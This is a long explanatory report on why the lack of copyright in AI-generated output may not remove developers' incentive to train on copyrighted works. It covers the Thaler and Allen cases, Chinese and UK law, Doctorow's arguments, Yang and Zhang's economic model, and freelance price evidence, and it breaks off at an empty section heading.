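# Why the lack of copyright in AI output does not remove the incentive to train on copyrighted works

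## What copyright law denies to AI output and what it leaves open

Copyright is the right to stop other people from copying a work. It covers books, pictures, recordings, films and software, and it begins automatically when someone records an original work in a lasting form, such as on paper or on a disk. The owner can refuse permission to copy the work or sell that permission. Copyright protects only expression, meaning the particular words, lines or notes, and leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use. In the United States it usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.

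The economic reason for granting such a right is to let creators recover their costs. A novel may take two years to write, while a second copy of the file costs next to nothing. If anyone may sell copies, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of copying, and the writer cannot recover the cost of writing the book. A work that costs F to create and c per copy pays for itself only if it sells q copies at a price p such that (p − c) × q is at least F. Unrestricted copying drives p down to c, so (p − c) × q falls to zero however many copies people buy. Copyright keeps p above c for a time. *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright Protection* (Dunning, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of the American law in much the same way: authors get limited rights so that they will create and publish, and the public is the intended beneficiary.

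Generated output, meaning text, images, music or video that an AI model produces in response to a user's instructions, often has no copyright owner, although a person who made something comparable by hand would own it. This ownership gap is narrower than the phrase "AI art has no copyright" implies. Some commentators conclude from the gap that companies have little to gain by replacing human creators with models trained on their works, since a product that anyone may copy should not earn much. How far that conclusion holds depends first on how wide the gap is.

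### The human authorship rule

The leading American case concerns *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, an image made by an AI system that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler called the Creativity Machine. Thaler applied to register the image in May 2019, naming the machine as sole author and himself as the claimant. The US Copyright Office refused. Thaler sued its head, Shira Perlmutter, and a federal district court in Washington sided with the Office in August 2023. The appeals court for the District of Columbia affirmed the decision on 18 March 2025. Economists have used the 2023 decision to measure how losing copyright affects prices.

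Congress never defined "author" in the Copyright Act of 1976, so the appeals judges inferred its meaning from the surrounding provisions. As Dunning and colleagues explain, an author under the Act can own property and transfers it by signature. The term of protection runs from the author's death, and surviving family members inherit. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, and a machine has no intentions. Thaler argued that a machine could be an author because a corporation can be one under the rule for works made for hire, which gives a company the copyright in what its employees make. The judges replied that Congress had only allowed the employer to be "considered" the author, and that a human employee still creates the work.

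Under the resulting human authorship rule, copyright protects only expression that a human contributed. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*), which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it.

The questions the judges left undecided matter at least as much to anyone who wants to sell generated output. Thaler had disclaimed any human contribution, so the judges did not need to decide how much a person must contribute to become an author. They did not consider whether a model's maker could be the author of its output, and they did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author. They left any change in the rule to Congress.

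### What a person can still protect

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), published that January after an inquiry that drew more than 10,000 comments, had already addressed how much human input is enough for copyright protection. Authors can use AI as an assistive tool without losing protection. For example, a film editor can use it to remove a crowd from a shot, and a novelist can ask a chatbot for ideas and then write the book. Material generated wholly by AI gets no protection. The Office decides the cases in between individually, looking for expression that a person controlled.

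Work made with AI can still contain human expression that copyright protects. A user may feed in a drawing of their own that remains visible in the output, alter the output creatively, or select and arrange many outputs into a larger work. The comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* is the standard example of arrangement. Its 2023 registration covers the human-written text and the author's arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual images, which the image generator Midjourney produced. On the US Copyright Office's view, then, a rival could copy a single picture from the book but could not reprint the book.

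In January 2025, the AI developer Invoke obtained a copyright registration for *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image made entirely of AI-generated material. According to Dunning and colleagues, the Copyright Office accepted that a person had shown enough authorship in selecting, coordinating and arranging the pieces. This protection is thin because it doesn't cover the individual pieces, so someone can take one and use it differently without copying anything Invoke owns.

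Between its first guidance in March 2023 and its January 2025 report, the Copyright Office registered hundreds of works that incorporate generated material, but each registration covers only the human part. Applicants must disclose any generated material beyond a trivial amount and describe what they contributed. A game company or publisher that edits and assembles generated material can own the assembled product and sue anyone who copies it whole. A seller of raw images, each made from one prompt, owns very little. Most of the ownership gap is in single items like these that nobody has reworked.

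### Whether prompting is authorship

The hardest dispute is over prompts, the written instructions a user gives to a model. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded, as several commenters had argued, that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. Universal Music Group compared the user to someone who asks a musician friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and then claims to have co-written it. The Authors Guild argued that if the same prompt can produce many different pictures, it is hard to say that the user determined the result.

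The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagreed, arguing that users are authors when their prompts are detailed enough that the output reflects their own conception. The Motion Picture Association warned that a flat rule against protection based on prompts would fail to account for how detailed prompts were likely to become. The Office partly allowed for this by basing its conclusion on the technology then generally available and promising to keep the matter under review. That conclusion could therefore change without any change in the statute if models come to follow instructions more closely.

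A court in Colorado is considering the question in *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, edited the result, and won first place with it at the Colorado State Fair. According to Reed Smith's *How to Navigate the Distinction Between AI-Generated Material and AI-Assistive Use*, Allen told the Copyright Office that he had entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times, but he kept the prompts confidential. The Office asked him to disclaim the generated material. He declined because he wanted copyright in the whole picture, and the Office refused his application. The refusal did not rule out a narrower claim to his own edits.

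Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* recounts that Allen likens Midjourney to a camera in the lawsuit and relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the 1884 case in which the Supreme Court accepted that a photographer can be an author. The comparison has some force, because a photographer also leaves much of the execution to a machine. But a photographer chooses the subject, the light and the moment, and the Office answers that Midjourney made the corresponding choices here. On 16 January 2026, the Office filed a cross-motion asking the court to uphold the refusal. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* summarises the motion as objecting to Allen claiming expression that Midjourney created.

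The law firm McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, when Faegre Drinker published *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. If Allen wins and higher courts agree, much prompted work in the United States will have a copyright owner.

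### China and the United Kingdom

Some Chinese courts have already ruled the way Allen hopes an American court will. In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court considered a portrait of a young woman that Li had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Liu, a blogger, had used the picture online without permission. The judges treated the software as a tool. They found that Li had made personal, creative choices in selecting the prompts and settings and adjusting them until the picture was what Li wanted, and they awarded Li 500 yuan, about 70 dollars. They also found that the model's designers were not the picture's authors.

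A court in Changshu, in Jiangsu province, reached a similar result in a case that became public in March 2025. The user had generated a picture of a heart-shaped structure on a waterfront with Midjourney and reworked it in image-editing software. The court protected the picture and awarded the user 10,000 yuan from companies that had used it. It did not extend protection to a physical installation built on the same idea, because copyright does not cover ideas. Both are first-instance decisions that do not bind other Chinese courts, so other users in China may win similar protection but are not assured of it.

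British law, by contrast, provides for copyright in computer-generated works, which it defines as works with no human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and protection lasts 50 years. For AI output, that person could be the user who wrote the prompt or the developer who built the model, and the wording does not settle which. It is also unclear how a work without a human author can meet the separate requirement of originality, which judges tie to an author's own intellectual effort. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation in which it favoured removing the provision unless respondents could show that it was beneficial. The provision remains in force unless an Act of Parliament removes it.

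Copyright is territorial, so the same AI-generated image can have a copyright owner in China but not in the United States. An argument that assumes AI output has no owner therefore applies only to particular countries, and only to particular kinds of output within them.

### Owning the output and training on the works

This report distinguishes three parties. The developer is the company that trains a model and sells access to it. The user is the person or firm that generates output with it. The creator is the person whose works the developer trained on. One person can have two of these roles, as when an illustrator whose drawings were used to train a model also pays to use it. The lack of copyright in the output affects the user first, because the user would be the natural owner if the output had one.

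Whether the developer needed permission to train is a separate question. Training involves copying works, often in very large numbers, and the creators' copyright in those works does not depend on the legal status of the output. In the United States the usual defence is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copied work; how much of it was copied; and the effect of the use on the work's market or value. American judges have begun to apply these factors to training and have not all reached the same result.

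Whether training was lawful and whether anyone owns the output are separate legal questions. A court could find that a developer trained lawfully on a million photographs and that nobody owns the pictures the model generates, or that the training was unlawful but a user owns a carefully edited result. The ruling in *Thaler* depended only on who made the picture, not on what the Creativity Machine had learned from. A generated picture that reproduces protected expression from an existing one can also infringe the older copyright, even if nobody owns the new picture.

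The lack of copyright in AI output could still affect fair use through the fourth factor, harm to the market for the original. How much harm the output can do depends on whether anyone finds it worth producing and selling. If the lack of copyright removed that incentive, creators would have little competition to fear. A dispute over an internet character gives some reason to doubt that it does. Tung Tung Sahur, a wooden drum with a face, arms and a baseball bat, is one of the AI-generated memes known as "Italian brainrot". According to WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, a story from August 2026, a young Indonesian made it in 15 minutes with seven prompts. It then appeared in *Steal a Brainrot*, a Roblox game with hundreds of thousands of people playing at any moment.

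Mementum Lab, a French company that represents the user who made the character, asked the game's maker, Do Big Studios, to negotiate a licence. Do Big went to court instead and argued that nobody owns Tung Tung Sahur because AI generated it. Mementum has countersued under trademark law, which protects signs that identify a product's source and does not require a human author. It has not tried to register a US copyright, and its lawyer told reporters that it has not ruled out action abroad. Mark McKenna, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, sees the trademark claim as a way to avoid the copyright question, but thinks the character might qualify for copyright because the standard of originality is low.

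If Do Big is right, the lack of copyright has cost the user a licence fee, and losses like that should discourage people from generating characters in the hope of licensing them. But the character has still helped to sell a game, and the money has gone to a firm that neither drew the character nor wrote the prompts. That firm has good reason to want more characters like it.

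## Economic theory: how output that nobody owns can still earn money

The game company Do Big Studios benefits if nobody owns the character Tung Tung Sahur. But a studio that generated its own characters with AI would be at a disadvantage, because rivals could use them in games and films without paying. Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and critic of large technology companies, argues from this that companies that want exclusive rights in what they sell will have to keep paying people to make it.

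### The argument that firms must keep paying people

Doctorow published *Everything Made By an AI Is In the Public Domain* in his newsletter, Pluralistic, in August 2023, a week after the district court's decision in *Thaler*. He argues that entertainment companies would love to stop paying creative workers, but they love copyright more and have campaigned for forty years to make it longer and broader. In his account, a studio that replaces its writers with a chatbot loses the copyright in its film, and anyone may then copy it, sell it, give it away or make a sequel without permission. Faced with that choice, Doctorow writes, "our bosses will pay us all day long".

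A studio might try to get around the lack of copyright by generating a script and paying a writer a small fee to polish it. Doctorow responded to this idea in *Supreme Court saves artists from AI*, published on Pluralistic in March 2026 after the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler*. Because a studio owns less when it pays for less human work, a light polish may leave it owning only the few lines the writer changed, and anyone can use the rest.

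Doctorow prefers this protection to a right to refuse training or charge for it, which many creators want. A few publishers, studios and record labels buy most creative work, so he expects them to demand that right in every contract and then license the training themselves. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Gans and Doctorow on AI Copyright* (2025), he predicts that Getty Images, which has sued AI companies, would use its own models to bankrupt photographers. But no company can make creators sign away the lack of copyright in AI output, because it is not a right that anyone holds. The post disagrees with most of Doctorow's views on AI, but it supports denying copyright to AI output and calls this the most practical suggestion so far for steering the technology towards social benefit.

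The argument would apply even if a model wrote scripts as well as the best screenwriters, because a studio still could not stop other people from filming them. But the argument assumes that the employer earns its money by keeping others from using the work. Film studios do, but this is much less true of the company that sells the model, or of a business that buys a picture for its own use.

### Selling the tool and using the output

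A developer such as Midjourney charges for access to its model, so it collects the same subscription whatever happens to a user's picture, even if it ends up on a rival's website. The developer needs to protect the model, and other laws already do that. The Copyright Office gave this as a reason in January 2025 for rejecting a special new right in AI output. According to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025), the Office cited patents, trade secrets and software copyright, as well as funding and the advantage of being first to market.

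The developer's income still depends indirectly on what users can do with the output, since someone who cannot earn anything from a picture will pay less to make it. But many users want to save money rather than sell pictures. Doctorow himself describes the AI business this way in his lecture *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (Pluralistic, 2025). He says AI companies promise employers that they can dismiss a worker, keep half the salary and pay the other half to the AI company. In his example, a hospital dismisses nine-tenths of its radiologists, saves 20 million dollars a year and pays 10 million of it to the AI company. He doubts that the AI could do the job. But if the hospital believes it can, copyright does not affect the decision, because hospitals do not sell copies of their diagnoses.

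In the same lecture, Doctorow argues that illustrators earn too little for their wages to matter to AI companies, which use generated pictures mainly to advertise what AI can do. He supports this with a joke about OpenAI's kombucha bill and gives no figures. If he is right, developers have a reason to train on illustrations that does not depend on who owns the output, because an advertisement works better when people copy it.

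Suppose a restaurant needs a drawing for its menu. An illustrator would charge 300 dollars, but an employee can generate an acceptable picture with AI for 15 dollars in wages and fees, so the restaurant saves 285 dollars. If a café across town copies the picture, the restaurant has still saved 285 dollars, because it never meant to sell the drawing, and the illustrator has still lost the commission.

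Doctorow accepts that the lack of copyright does not matter to people who generate pictures to amuse themselves and their friends, and he counts this among the uses that do not harm creative workers. The restaurant does not need copyright either, but its picture replaced paid work.

The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel discuss a musical example in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025), a collection that the Copyright Office published without taking a position on its ideas. Recording artists often buy songs from songwriters. If a model can supply a good enough song for much less, some artists will use the model instead and songwriters will lose income. Other singers could record the same song, but the artist would still own their own recording. Not every such record would take a sale from a songwriter. Reimers and Waldfogel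 add that some would not otherwise exist, because a beginner may be unable to afford a songwriter.

Film studios can use output they do not own. Privacy World's *Copyrighting AI-Generated Works Requires Sufficient Human Control Over the Expressive Elements* (2025) explains that a film with AI-generated special effects keeps its copyright, even though the effects are not copyrighted. To reuse a generated explosion, a rival would have to separate it from footage that the studio owns. Doctorow gives the similar example of an editor who uses AI to change where 200 extras are looking. A studio can therefore replace some of its effects artists with AI without giving up its rights in the film.

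### Selling output that anyone may copy

Selling AI output is harder, because copiers can undercut the price. Whether the seller can still break even depends on how much the work cost to make. Suppose a novelist spends 80,000 dollars' worth of time on a book and earns 4 dollars a copy. The novelist has to sell 20,000 copies before copying pushes the price down. Someone who generates a colouring book in an evening for 80 dollars, and also earns 4 dollars a copy, has to sell 20. The harm from copying depends on how quickly the price falls, as Lutes notes in the introduction to the collection, and 20 copies might sell before any copier notices the book.

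Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that, in general, people will make enough AI works without copyright if the works are cheap enough to make. They treat how much the works cost to make as an open empirical question.

A seller can also offer thousands of items, most of which earn too little to be worth copying. But a copier can wait to see which item sells well and copy only that one, so selling in volume protects income from many small sales better than income from a hit.

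Copiers also need to know which items are free to take. Techdirt's *AI Is Making Many People Rethink Copyright* (2025) argues that vast amounts of the AI-generated text, images and sound online are probably in the public domain. But a picture rarely comes with a record of how it was made, and a copier who guesses wrong may infringe a human artist's copyright. Sellers who don't disclose their use of AI benefit from that doubt. Reimers and Waldfogel warn that if nobody can tell AI works from human ones, sellers have a strong commercial motive to hide their use of AI and will face no penalty for doing so.

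Contracts also give some protection, because an agency can forbid its client to resell a picture. The contract does not bind a stranger who finds the picture online, but by then the agency has its fee. A trademark, which Mementum Lab is relying on for Tung Tung Sahur, can also help, but it does not stop all copying of a picture.

Human work in AI output can protect more of the output in practice than Doctorow's remarks on polishing imply. The U.S. Copyright Office registered *Rose Enigma*, a realistic picture that an AI system generated from the artist's hand drawing of a masked face with roses. The registration covers the drawing where it remains visible and excludes the realistic nose and lips, the lighting and the shadows. But anyone who copies the whole picture also copies the drawing. Doctorow's point is stronger when a writer adds a few lines to a generated script, because a rival who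 knows which lines the writer added can cut them.

### Free copies as competitors

Free copying hurts people who sell AI output, but it can also hurt illustrators. Suppose a buyer values an illustrator's drawing at 250 dollars and a less suitable generated picture at 120. If somebody owned the generated picture and charged 100 dollars, the buyer would gain 20 dollars by buying it, and the illustrator could match that gain while charging up to 230. If anyone may copy the generated picture, its price falls towards zero and the buyer's gain rises towards 120 dollars, so the most the illustrator can charge falls towards 130.

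The lack of copyright in a generated picture would help the illustrator only if it kept the picture from being made. That is unlikely for ordinary pictures because they cost so little to generate. In *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (2024), the law professor Mark Lemley describes an endless supply of new content at essentially no cost. Catanzaro, writing on copyright's incentive theory, expects the oversupply to become "a perfect substitute" as the cost of automated production approaches zero. "Perfect" seems too strong for a novel that people buy because they like the author, though it may be nearly right for a stock photograph of an office.

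Cheap generation also limits what copyright in AI output could be worth. If a buyer can generate a similar picture for fifty cents, a seller cannot charge much more than that for an existing one, even with copyright. Sellers of generic pictures therefore lose little when the law denies them copyright. Prices for AI art on freelance platforms fell after the 2023 ruling, so some buyers do pay for ownership, but copyright is worth most when buyers want a particular work and will not accept a similar one.

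### Films, games and characters

A short head start and secrecy do little to protect a studio's earnings from a film character. Fans want that particular character, not one that looks a bit like it, and the studio can earn from it for decades through sequels, games and toys. A toy maker pays for a licence because its competitors cannot sell the same toy without one. A famous character is also well worth copying, and rivals have years to do it. Secrecy is hard to maintain because a film has a large crew and a lawsuit would expose how the studio made the character.

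Hiring a person to design a character costs little compared with the licence fees the character may bring in. Suppose a studio expects 50 million dollars in licence fees from a character and could save 100,000 dollars by generating the design. If the studio has more than a 1 in 500 chance of losing all those fees for lack of copyright, the expected loss is greater than the saving. A game studio faces the same choice when it decides whether to generate its main character.

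Doctorow's argument holds in these industries for anything that others would want to reuse, such as the main characters, the plot and the script. The lack of copyright in AI output does much less to protect the jobs of people who make backgrounds, effects or early sketches, and it doesn't guarantee any minimum number of jobs. One writer who actually writes the script can give the studio as good a copyright as ten would, so a tool that makes that writer faster could still put the other nine out of work.

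In 2023 Doctorow thought the district court's ruling had strengthened the position of the Hollywood writers then on strike, because studios could no longer hope to replace them with AI and keep copyright in the result. The writers won terms that let them use AI but prevent studios from requiring it. But Pluralistic credits this outcome to the Writers Guild's right to bargain with all the studios at once, so it is weak evidence for the effect of copyright alone.

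### A model with degrees of protection

Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, treat the protection of AI output as a matter of degree. Yang is a management scholar at London Business School and Zhang a law professor at the University of Southern California, and they revised the paper in December 2025. Each creator in their economic model can make a work by hand, make one with AI, or make nothing and earn zero. A work is either good, with a value of 1 to consumers, or worthless. The expected payoffs are:

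- By hand: βx − c_H
- With AI: φβ[λX + (1−λ)x] − c_A − p

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | The creator's skill, which is the chance that a work made by hand is good | From 0 to 1 |
| β | The share of a good work's value that its creator can collect under full copyright | 1 |
| c_H | The creator's cost of making a work by hand | 0.5 |
| φ | The protection of AI output as a fraction of the protection of human work | Varies |
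| X | The quality of the AI model, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 |
| λ | The degree of automation, or how far the result depends on the AI model rather than the creator's skill | 0.5 |
| c_A | The creator's own cost of making a work with AI, apart from the tool's price | 0.1 |
| p | The price of using the tool for one work | 0 |

The values are invented. Yang and Zhang assume that β is below 1, and setting it at 1 only simplifies the arithmetic. They also set a minimum for φ, because creators can earn something from unprotected output, for instance by selling it directly to a publisher.

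Take a creator with a skill of 0.6. Working by hand pays 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. At φ = 0.5, working with AI pays 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.3) − 0.1 = 0.2, so this creator uses AI. At φ = 0.25 the AI payoff falls to 0.05 and the creator goes back to working by hand. The same comparison for every level of skill, with skills spread evenly between 0 and 1, gives these results:

| Protection φ | Make nothing | Use AI | Work by hand | Good human works per 100 creators |
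|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | Everybody | Nobody | 0 |
| 0.5 | Nobody | Skill below 0.73 | Skill above 0.73 | 23 |
| 0.25 | Skill below 0.20 | Skill 0.20 to 0.54 | Skill above 0.54 | 35 |
| Below about 0.18 | Skill below 0.50 | Nobody | Skill above 0.50 | 37.5 |

Less protection for AI output leads more people to work by hand, as Doctorow expects. But most of the AI users at φ = 0.25 have skills below 0.50 and would make nothing without AI. Only those with skills between 0.50 and 0.54 would otherwise make works by hand.

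AI output needs less protection to be worth selling as AI tools get cheaper and better. Creators stop using AI when φ falls below (c_A + p) / [λβX + (1−λ)c_H], which is 0.1 / 0.55, or about 0.18, in the example. This threshold falls in proportion to the cost of using AI, so if c_A drops from 0.1 to 0.02, creators will use AI even when φ is only 0.04. A better AI model also lowers the threshold, but in this example even a perfect one would lower it only to 0.13.

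The economic model supports Doctorow when protection is the only source of value, because φ multiplies everything a creator earns from AI work. But a business that uses a picture itself gets the same value whatever φ is. Suppose an office worker with a skill of 0.2 makes a picture for the firm's own brochure, and the firm gets the full value of 1 if it is good. The expected gain is 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3. An illustrator with a skill of 0.9 can compete only by charging 0.6 or less. If the AI model's quality rises to 0.9, the most the illustrator can charge falls to 0.45. That is less than the illustrator's cost of 0.5, so the firm stops hiring illustrators even though nobody owns its pictures. Yang and Zhang say that they leave out consumers who use AI directly, and that adding them could yield further insights.

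Yang and Zhang also leave out most of the competition between AI output and human work. They assume that AI output usually differs enough from the works it was trained on that it doesn't directly replace them, so a large supply of AI pictures does not lower the price of human ones in their model. Creators stop working by hand only because they earn more with AI, not because they lose customers. Yang and Zhang also assume that people can tell AI works from human ones, citing labelling rules in China and California. A seller who can pass off AI work as human would in effect have a higher φ than the law grants.

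### Protection of output and payment for training

The full model has two periods. A regulator first sets φ and a payment, f, that the developer owes for each work it trains on. Creators then choose how to work, given an AI model of quality X₁. In the second period, the developer trains on human works, raises the quality to X₂ and sets a new price, and creators choose again. Yang and Zhang assume that only good human works improve the AI model. Competition limits the developer to a break-even price, so users pay f through the price of the tool.

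When f is zero, the developer trains on every work it can get, whatever the level of φ. So when training is free, the lack of copyright in the output does not remove the incentive to train. Real training also takes computing power and staff, which the model does not include, so very low protection might discourage some of it.

When the developer has to pay for works, φ affects how much it can afford. In the example, raising X by 0.1 is worth λφβ × 0.1 to each user, which is 0.05 under full protection but 0.0125 at φ = 0.25. The developer can then recover only a quarter as much from each user for the same improvement. Without copyright in the output, the developer has a reason to pay less for works, though it would still use them if they were free.

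The effects of f and φ depend on how much unused training material exists. London Business School's article about the research, *To copyright or not to copyright*, gives video generation as an example where material is abundant and text as one where it is running out.

When training material is abundant, free training gives the best AI model, as well as the highest social welfare and total income for creators in the second period. Stronger protection for AI output (a higher φ) also raises creators' income. Its effect on consumers is mixed, because creators keep more of each work's value but produce more good AI works. If the AI model is good enough at the start, free training with full protection for AI output is best in the long run for creators' income and social welfare. A higher φ narrows the gap in AI quality between free and paid training, so it can partly offset the loss in quality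 from paying creators.

These results measure the combined income of all creators, including those who use AI. In the model, AI output takes no customers from human work, so a better tool can never make a creator worse off. The results are therefore poor evidence that free training would benefit an illustrator who competes with AI pictures.

With no unused material, the developer depends on what people made by hand in the first period. Paying for it makes training more expensive but also encourages people to make more works by hand. If the payment f is very high, the developer buys nothing and creators receive no training income. In Yang and Zhang's numerical examples, a moderate payment gives the best AI model and the highest long-run welfare. Free training does better when φ is low, but payment does better when φ is high, because strong protection for AI output draws people away from the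 human work that the developer needs. Yang says in the London Business School article that anyone who wants to grant more copyright to AI output must also strengthen compensation for people's original work.

The best φ also depends on the regulator's goal. When material is scarce, a regulator who cares only about consumers chooses the lowest φ in all of these examples, while one who cares about AI progress or total welfare prefers a substantially higher φ, together with payment for training. But if training has to be free, the lowest φ is best for AI progress. Yang and Zhang chose the parameters for illustration, so the examples show how the two policies can interact but do not estimate the right level of either.

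The invented example shows why low protection can help AI progress when training is free. Yang and Zhang's formula for the material needed to improve an AI model is (1/k) × log[(1 − X₁) / (1 − X₂)], where k measures how efficiently the developer trains and is set at 5 in most of their examples. If the model starts at a quality of 0.6 and the developer can train it only on the good human works in the table above, it reaches 0.93 at φ = 0.25 and 0.87 at φ = 0.5. At φ = 1 it stays at 0.6, because nobody has made anything by hand.

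At φ = 0.15, the outcome Doctorow hopes for lasts only one period. Nobody uses AI at first, and everyone with skill above 0.50 works by hand. The developer trains on their works for free and raises the quality of its AI model to 0.94. That is good enough for creators with skills between about 0.39 and 0.51 to start using AI, although its output has no more protection than before.

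## What happened to prices when a court refused copyright to AI art

In Yang and Zhang's model, the regulator can set φ at almost any level. The most direct evidence of how much value AI art keeps in practice without copyright comes from online marketplaces where clients hire freelancers by the project. Li, Cheah and Kim studied these markets in *AI art in the gig economy* (*Decision Support Systems*, 2025). According to Yang and Zhang, who cite the study, prices for AI-generated art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32% after the district court ruled against Thaler in August 2023.

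The figure comes second-hand from a one-sentence citation. The citation omits the platforms, the period, the number of projects clients bought, what Li, Cheah and Kim compared AI art with, and how they checked the result.

Many things moved the price of AI art in 2023, so an estimate of the ruling's effect depends mostly on what AI art is compared with. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the price change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. If AI art projects fell from 100 dollars to 60 while comparable human projects fell from 100 to 92, the estimated effect of the ruling would be a drop of 40 − 8 = 32 dollars. This estimate is wrong if the ruling also changes the price of human art. It would be too large if clients who need ownership switch to illustrators and push their prices up, and too small if cheaper AI art draws other clients away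 from illustrators.

Taken at face value, the figure means that a client who would have paid 100 dollars for an AI art project before the ruling paid about 68 afterwards. Clients paid less without ownership, but they still paid for a picture they could use and for the freelancer's time. *Artists are losing work, wages, and hope*, a journalist's report on illustrators and other artists, may explain why. Corporate clients will often accept AI art that they cannot copyright, especially if the public will never see it.

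If φ were 0.68 in the invented example from Yang and Zhang's model, everyone with skill below about 0.92 would use AI. Freelancers' fees correspond only loosely to φ, because they also pay for work that copyright does not affect.

### What buyers learned from the ruling

The ruling did not change the law much. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Politico that it "changes absolutely nothing", because AI-generated works were already uncopyrightable (Website Planet quotes the remark). If the ruling caused the fall in prices, it was probably because some clients had not known the rule or had doubted that courts would uphold it.

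The value that clients put on ownership could therefore be larger than 32%. Suppose the price equals what a client is willing to pay, and the client values the use of a picture at 68 dollars and certain ownership of it at V. If the client thinks before the ruling that the probability of getting ownership is π, the price is 68 + πV. The ruling reduces π to zero, so the price falls by πV, from 100 dollars to 68. Ownership must then have been worth 32 dollars to a client who had been sure of getting it, but 64 dollars to one who had thought the chances were even. For the second client, that is nearly half of the 132 dollars that a picture with certain ownership would have been worth.

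Clients may also have overestimated how much protection the ruling took away. Within days of the ruling, Hummel and Talcott (2023) pointed out in a law firm alert, *AI's Artistry Denied*, that works made with some human involvement might still qualify for protection. A client who read only the headlines could have offered less for heavily edited pictures as well as unedited ones. That part of the price drop should fade as clients learn that the Copyright Office registers the human part of such works.

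Clients kept buying AI-generated material. Freelancers' earnings on Upwork from AI-generated video and video editing rose by 329% in 2025, according to company figures reported in Economics Online's *AI video generation is lowering barriers to entry in the gig economy*. The category includes editing and may have started from a small base, and total earnings don't measure the price per job. Still, this growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that clients were avoiding AI because of concerns about ownership.

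### Other pressures on freelance prices

AI was already changing freelance markets for reasons unrelated to ownership. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) compared Upwork contracts from before and after the release of ChatGPT, which came nine months before the ruling. In the job categories most exposed to AI, the skills and experience in a freelancer's profile became less predictive of client demand after the release, while hourly rates became more predictive. Freelancers in those categories therefore have less room to charge more than the lowest bidder, regardless of who owns the work.

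In interviews for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), Bangladeshi freelancers described pressure on their prices. Sajjad Hossain, a student who gave up graphic design for academic writing, recalled an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars. Designers now charge one to three dollars. Hossain blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then AI and template sites such as Canva. Another freelancer, Israt, said clients defended a low offer with "I can do this with AI, too," an argument that could work even if they never used AI.

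Sales can rise when prices fall. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) studied a leading Chinese platform for outsourced art after an advanced image generator leaked. They report that average prices fell by 64% while orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%. These figures are consistent if they are changes in logarithms, a common form for such estimates, since −0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57. As ordinary percentages of the same totals, the changes in price and orders would imply that revenue fell by a fifth, since 0.36 × 2.21 is about 0.80. If the figures are logarithmic, prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%.

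The leak made pictures cheaper to produce, but the court ruling did not, so a similar surge in orders after the ruling is less likely. Lower prices alone might still have attracted some new clients. Sellers of AI art would have needed nearly 50% more orders to earn as much as before at 68% of the old price.

### Freelancers, developers and illustrators

The sellers in Li, Cheah and Kim's study are freelancers, so a fall in prices directly reduces their income. A developer loses money only if freelancers cancel their subscriptions or use the model less. Suppose a freelancer pays 30 dollars a month for an image generator and sells 20 pictures a month at 50 dollars each. If the price falls by 32%, the freelancer's monthly revenue drops from 1,000 dollars to 680, which still easily covers the subscription, so the developer keeps the customer. A freelancer who sells one picture a month for 40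 dollars would now get about 27, which is less than the subscription price, and would cancel.

The ruling could help or hurt illustrators. A publisher that needs to own the copyright in its cover art has a new reason to hire an illustrator, while a café that only wants wall art can now get the AI version for a third less. The fall in price does not show which kind of client is more common, and the mix may differ for music or text.

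### Contracts in place of copyright

Developers have partly addressed the lack of copyright by contract. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, the user owns the output "as between you and OpenAI", as far as the law permits, and OpenAI transfers to the user all its rights in the output, "if any". The *Business terms* use the same wording for companies. This settles a possible dispute between OpenAI and its customer, but if nobody has a copyright in the picture, OpenAI has none to transfer. The consumer terms also state that other users may receive similar output, which the transfer does not cover.

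OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, address a different risk. OpenAI promises to indemnify customers of its API, which companies use to build its models into their own products, against claims that the output infringes someone else's intellectual property. The exceptions depend partly on what the customer knew or should have known. The promise gives customers no right to sue anyone who copies a generated picture, but for a business that uses the picture in only one advertisement, protection from lawsuits may be worth more than ownership.

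Terms like these can matter more where the law allows copyright in prompted work. According to SCL, the judges in the Changshu case first considered Midjourney's user agreement, which gives users the rights in their output with very few exceptions, and then the user's creative choices. Neither side appealed, so the decision took effect.

### Studio rules on finished work

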